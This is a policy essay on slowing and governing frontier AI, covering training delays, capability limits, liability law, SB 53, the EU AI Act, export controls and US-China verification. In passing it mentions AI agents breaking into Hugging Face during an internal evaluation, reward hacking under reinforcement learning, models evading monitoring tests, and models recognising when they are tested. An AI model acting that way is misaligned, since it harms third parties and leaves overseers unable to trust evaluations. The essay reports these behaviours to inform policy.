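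David Karger, an MIT computer scientist, argued that people still disagree about what is ethical after thousands of years, and that faster computers "won't change the arguments one bit." Chris Savage, a legal expert in Washington, likewise wrote that we lack a definition of doing AI right, not the computing power to do it. They were right, but their point applies to only some of the failures since. For example, it was clear without a theory of ethics that AI agents shouldn't break into Hugging Face. Micah Altman, a social and information scientist at MIT, came closer to the present difficulty because he also raised the problem of teaching ethical rules to learning systems.

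Gregory Shannon of Carnegie Mellon University worried that quantum computers would still be expensive in 2030, so a wealthy developer might use one to build a model with hidden features that inspectors without one couldn't find. Small quantum processors have turned out to be easy to rent, though large, reliable ones will probably be scarce at first. Nobody has yet built a useful AI model that only a quantum computer can inspect. Shannon's broader worry, that inspectors would lack access that developers have, has come true with ordinary hardware. Even METR depends on Anthropic for the data it needs to assess the company's progress.

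The argument that has held up best is that quantum computing and ethical AI are largely separate questions. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, expected that quantum computers might one day speed up AI training, but thought this would only mean "spending less electricity and time to compute the same solution." Glenn Edens, a former vice president at the research company PARC, correctly predicted that quantum computing would miss the first wave of commercial AI.

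Quantum computing could still make AI harder to keep safe by speeding it up. Altman wrote that if quantum computers ever sped up computing broadly, ethical AI would become more urgent. Sevilla and Moreno worried that cheap computing power would let developers find AI systems by brute-force search instead of designing them, which would make the systems harder to understand. If the neural-network method that Spiropulu and Neven describe ever worked, developers could train much larger models much sooner. Safety researchers could use the same machines, but they would still have to judge much of their work slowly and by hand.

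## How laws, agreements and company policies can change the balance

Quantum computers probably won't make AI safer by themselves, and competition gives developers reasons to hurry. Governments and companies can still favor careful work by slowing dangerous research, speeding up protective research, penalizing carelessness, or limiting who gets powerful technology. Most of these measures are only a few years old and some are still proposals, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

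### Delaying a model

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The rest of the company's research continues, so the model it starts training in January will benefit from two more months of improvements in methods. The company mainly loses the help that a stronger model would have given its researchers for six weeks. If that help would have sped up their work by 6%, losing it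 for 42 days sets them back about two and a half days. The 6% is an invented figure that happens to fit the estimate. Lifland's group used a much more detailed model, and thinks its estimate is slightly too low.

A *waiting period* targets that help directly. The developer trains a new model but can't use it to build more capable AI until a set time has passed. Anthropic will try this for 14 days with each new frontier model, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Lifland's medians, which have wide uncertainty around them, are:

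| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures measure only how much later the danger arrives. A delay also helps if people use it to prepare. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring. OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models in September, asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety. If those people make it much harder to steal a model's weights, six weeks could be worth far more than three days.

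Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date, and only it will decide when the security work is good enough. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. Safety research can be hard to separate from other research, as the history of RLHF shows.

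### Agreed limits on capability

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a limit and stay below it until they could show adequate safeguards, after which the limit would rise. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI proposes to define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

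Kaplan considers this an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general index of capabilities. A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its more capable o3.

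According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure. A company at the limit could keep its base model small and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Loss figures from different companies also aren't directly comparable, because each company measures loss on its own collection of text. The companies would need to use a common collection and keep it out of their training data.

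Kaplan would combine an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. Kaplan and OpenAI disagree less than it seems, since OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on loss alone. His proposed measures also have a weakness, because models increasingly recognize when people are testing them.

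### Paying for protection and setting deadlines

Governments can speed up protective work by funding it, but the US government has provided little so far. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. Companies invested over 25,000 times as much in AI in 2024.

Modest sums can still do a lot in the right place. Anthropic spent $100,000 on computing to find the weakness in HAWK, so $10 million would cover the computing for a hundred such searches. A few more paid developers at the PHP Foundation might have fixed PHP's critical flaw sooner. DARPA's contest has already used public money to fund AI systems that find and repair flaws.

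In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks. They look for measures that would have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. They recommend public support for technologies that help society withstand disruption from AI. Repairing old software fits these criteria well because it also protects people against ordinary criminals.

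Deadlines cost the government less because suppliers and agencies do much of the spending. The federal encryption deadlines are the clearest example, but the main ones are at least four years away, so nobody can measure their effect yet.

### Making carelessness expensive

Much of the harm from a careless developer falls on other people. Suppose a company could remove a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders by spending $50 million to isolate its tests from the internet. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected damage, so it is worthwhile for society. But a company that never has to pay for the damage saves $50 million by skipping the precaution. If there is a 60% chance that a court would make the company pay, skipping the precaution costs it $60 million on average, so it has a reason to act. If the chance is 40%, the average cost is only $40 million, and the company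 still saves money by skipping the precaution.

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if victims can find out what happened and prove it. It also stops working when the damage exceeds what the company owns. A company worth $100 billion could pay for at most 2% of the damage from a $5 trillion pandemic, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

California is testing this approach in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is too new to have changed much. It matters because the agents were in an internal evaluation, where customers have no influence but a court can still make the company pay.

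In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with an AI law. Amodei also wants regulation, because he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. The pandemic example is a good reason to agree with him.

### The laws in force and the bills in Congress

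California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Its main provisions, like those of New York's RAISE Act, apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether this spares them the burden.

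SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which has become a serious gap. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most companies.

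Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around the scale of pretraining could miss progress from other methods. Caputo was right about this legal problem, although pretraining did not hit a wall as Caputo thought it might.

The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, a far stronger incentive than SB 53's $1 million fine.

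Congress has passed nothing comparable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more activity when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist. The bills differ widely:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, reports after a first look that it adds an emergency power to shut systems down but permanently prevents states from making their own rules in this area. If the responsible federal official chose not to enforce it, nobody else could.
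- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.
- Amodei's outline for a future bill would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. States could go beyond it.

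Disclosure rules are the easiest to pass and to satisfy on paper. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use. He worries that a determined company could game a required risk report. Evaluators inside the company could catch this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let some in. But Mowshowitz finds that they haven't given these evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

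### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The same researchers estimate that distillation cuts that lead by about half, which fits the average gap of roughly seven months that Epoch AI has measured.

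Export controls account for only part of the 16-fold difference, since American companies also have more money. Smuggling and foreign cloud services weaken the controls. Mowshowitz lists three bills Amodei supports that would tighten them. One of these, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. Chip controls slow the spread of capabilities but can't stop it, and they do nothing about a model whose developer has already published its weights.

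In September 2024, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export quantum computers with 34 or more physical qubits and low enough error rates, along with some of the equipment for making them. Several allied countries adopted similar rules.

There is no estimate of their effect comparable to the 13 months for chips. They probably matter less, because the estimated size of a quantum computer that could break encryption has fallen largely through better circuits and error correction, which researchers publish openly. Some of the smallest designs come from a French company. Replacing old encryption protects against a quantum computer no matter who builds it.

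### Rules that come too early or too late

When a technology is new, regulators don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it and resist change. People often call this the Collingridge dilemma, and the speed of AI development makes it worse. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree that needs a whole day to say hello.

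*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes handling AI risk management the way software companies handle new products, by releasing an early version and improving it. A company makes an *if-then commitment*, such as "if a model can do this dangerous thing, then we will add these protections before releasing it." The first version will be vague and badly justified, but the company learns from trying to follow it. Critics should ask how often the company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions.

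Revising a company policy works well when it improves the rules, but a company can also revise a rule because it has become inconvenient. The blog Live in the Future describes how Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop development if its models outpaced its safety measures, then replaced that promise with nonbinding goals in February 2026.

The remedy is to let someone other than the company approve changes. Congress could write the condition into law and leave an agency to adjust the numbers, as Amodei suggests for the waiting period. The numbers need to be adjustable because they can go out of date quickly, as SB 53's threshold did within a year.

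### Why countries stay out of agreements

Suppose ten countries can each choose to restrain dangerous AI work. A country that does so loses 3 units but makes all ten countries, including itself, safer by 1 unit each. If all ten restrain their work, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. If only nine do, the tenth gains 9. Each country therefore does better by not restraining its work, but if none of them do, nobody gains anything.

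Members can change this by penalizing outsiders. If they deny outsiders trade worth 3 units, staying out is worth only 6 and joining is better. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, restricts trade in them with countries outside the treaty, and every member of the United Nations has joined. For AI, advanced chips are the most obvious thing to withhold.

It also helps that only two countries, the United States and China, build nearly all frontier models. If two countries did all the dangerous work in this example, each one's restraint would make both countries 5 units safer. That is more than the 3 units it would give up, so it would benefit from restraint even if the other country showed none. That changes if each government also counts falling behind the other as a large loss, as many officials do with AI.

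At a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to notify each other of AI incidents. According to Xataka, they haven't yet decided what counts as an incident or which ones they must report. Chinese government advisers have since rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who advises on national AI strategy, called development "paramount" and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, recommends regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and compulsory incident reports. His proposal is much less than the pause some American researchers want, but it overlaps with SB 53 and the EU's rules.

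### Checking that nobody cheats

An agreement to hold back AI would need checks that work even when governments distrust each other. Inspectors could count the chips in the large data centers where developers train frontier models and examine a random sample. If a country used 1% of its declared chips for a secret training run, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run.

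Inspectors could require a chip to save snapshots of the model during training so they can check what the chip was doing. They would then rerun some of the steps between two snapshots and see whether the result matches. A country that lied about the training would have to invent a sequence of snapshots that passed this check.

Sampling can't detect chips that a country never declared, so inspectors would also need sales records and a way to confirm where chips are. More efficient training makes their job harder. If developers can build a frontier model with a tenth of the computing power, a cheater needs to hide only a tenth as many chips.

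Fist and his co-authors want the government to pay for better verification technology now, so that it exists if leaders ever want an agreement. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" goes further, proposing that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls some of the plan's methods for preventing cheating "far-out" and doubts that leaders would cooperate so readily.

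### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

The most common objection to these measures is that careful developers who slow down will be overtaken by careless ones. Amodei accepts part of this objection. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause partly for this reason.

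The objection assumes that followers keep their speed when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. These companies distill American models, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy training data once it gets cheaper. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept their full speed, a seven-month lead would last seven months. If the lack of new American models to learn from halved the Chinese companies' speed, the lead would last 14 months. A Chinese company that caught up would then have to make further advances on its own, with far less computing power.

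Slower American research would also shorten the lead less than people expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies could therefore give up half their computing power and lose about three months. Giving up fifteen-sixteenths would eliminate that advantage. Holding back finished models instead of slowing research might not shorten the lead at all, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy.

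These estimates rely on past trends, which automated AI research could break. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, the first country to reach that point might pull away quickly, and losing a few months would matter much more. American defenses against distillation are also improving. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its own have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown would hold Chinese companies back less because they would depend less on American models.

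The objection to pausing alone is strongest between companies in the same country. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can count on a lead of several months over the other, so a long pause by one would probably just move customers and researchers to its rival. A law that binds both removes this problem, so companies that want to slow down have good reason to ask for one.

Restraint can spread without a law. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there also encourages its rivals to race.

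Whether the United States can act alone therefore depends on how much delay is needed, and it can if a few well-used months are enough. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

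Qian doubts that American officials would do so even with a larger lead. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, so a longer lead doesn't reassure them. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.
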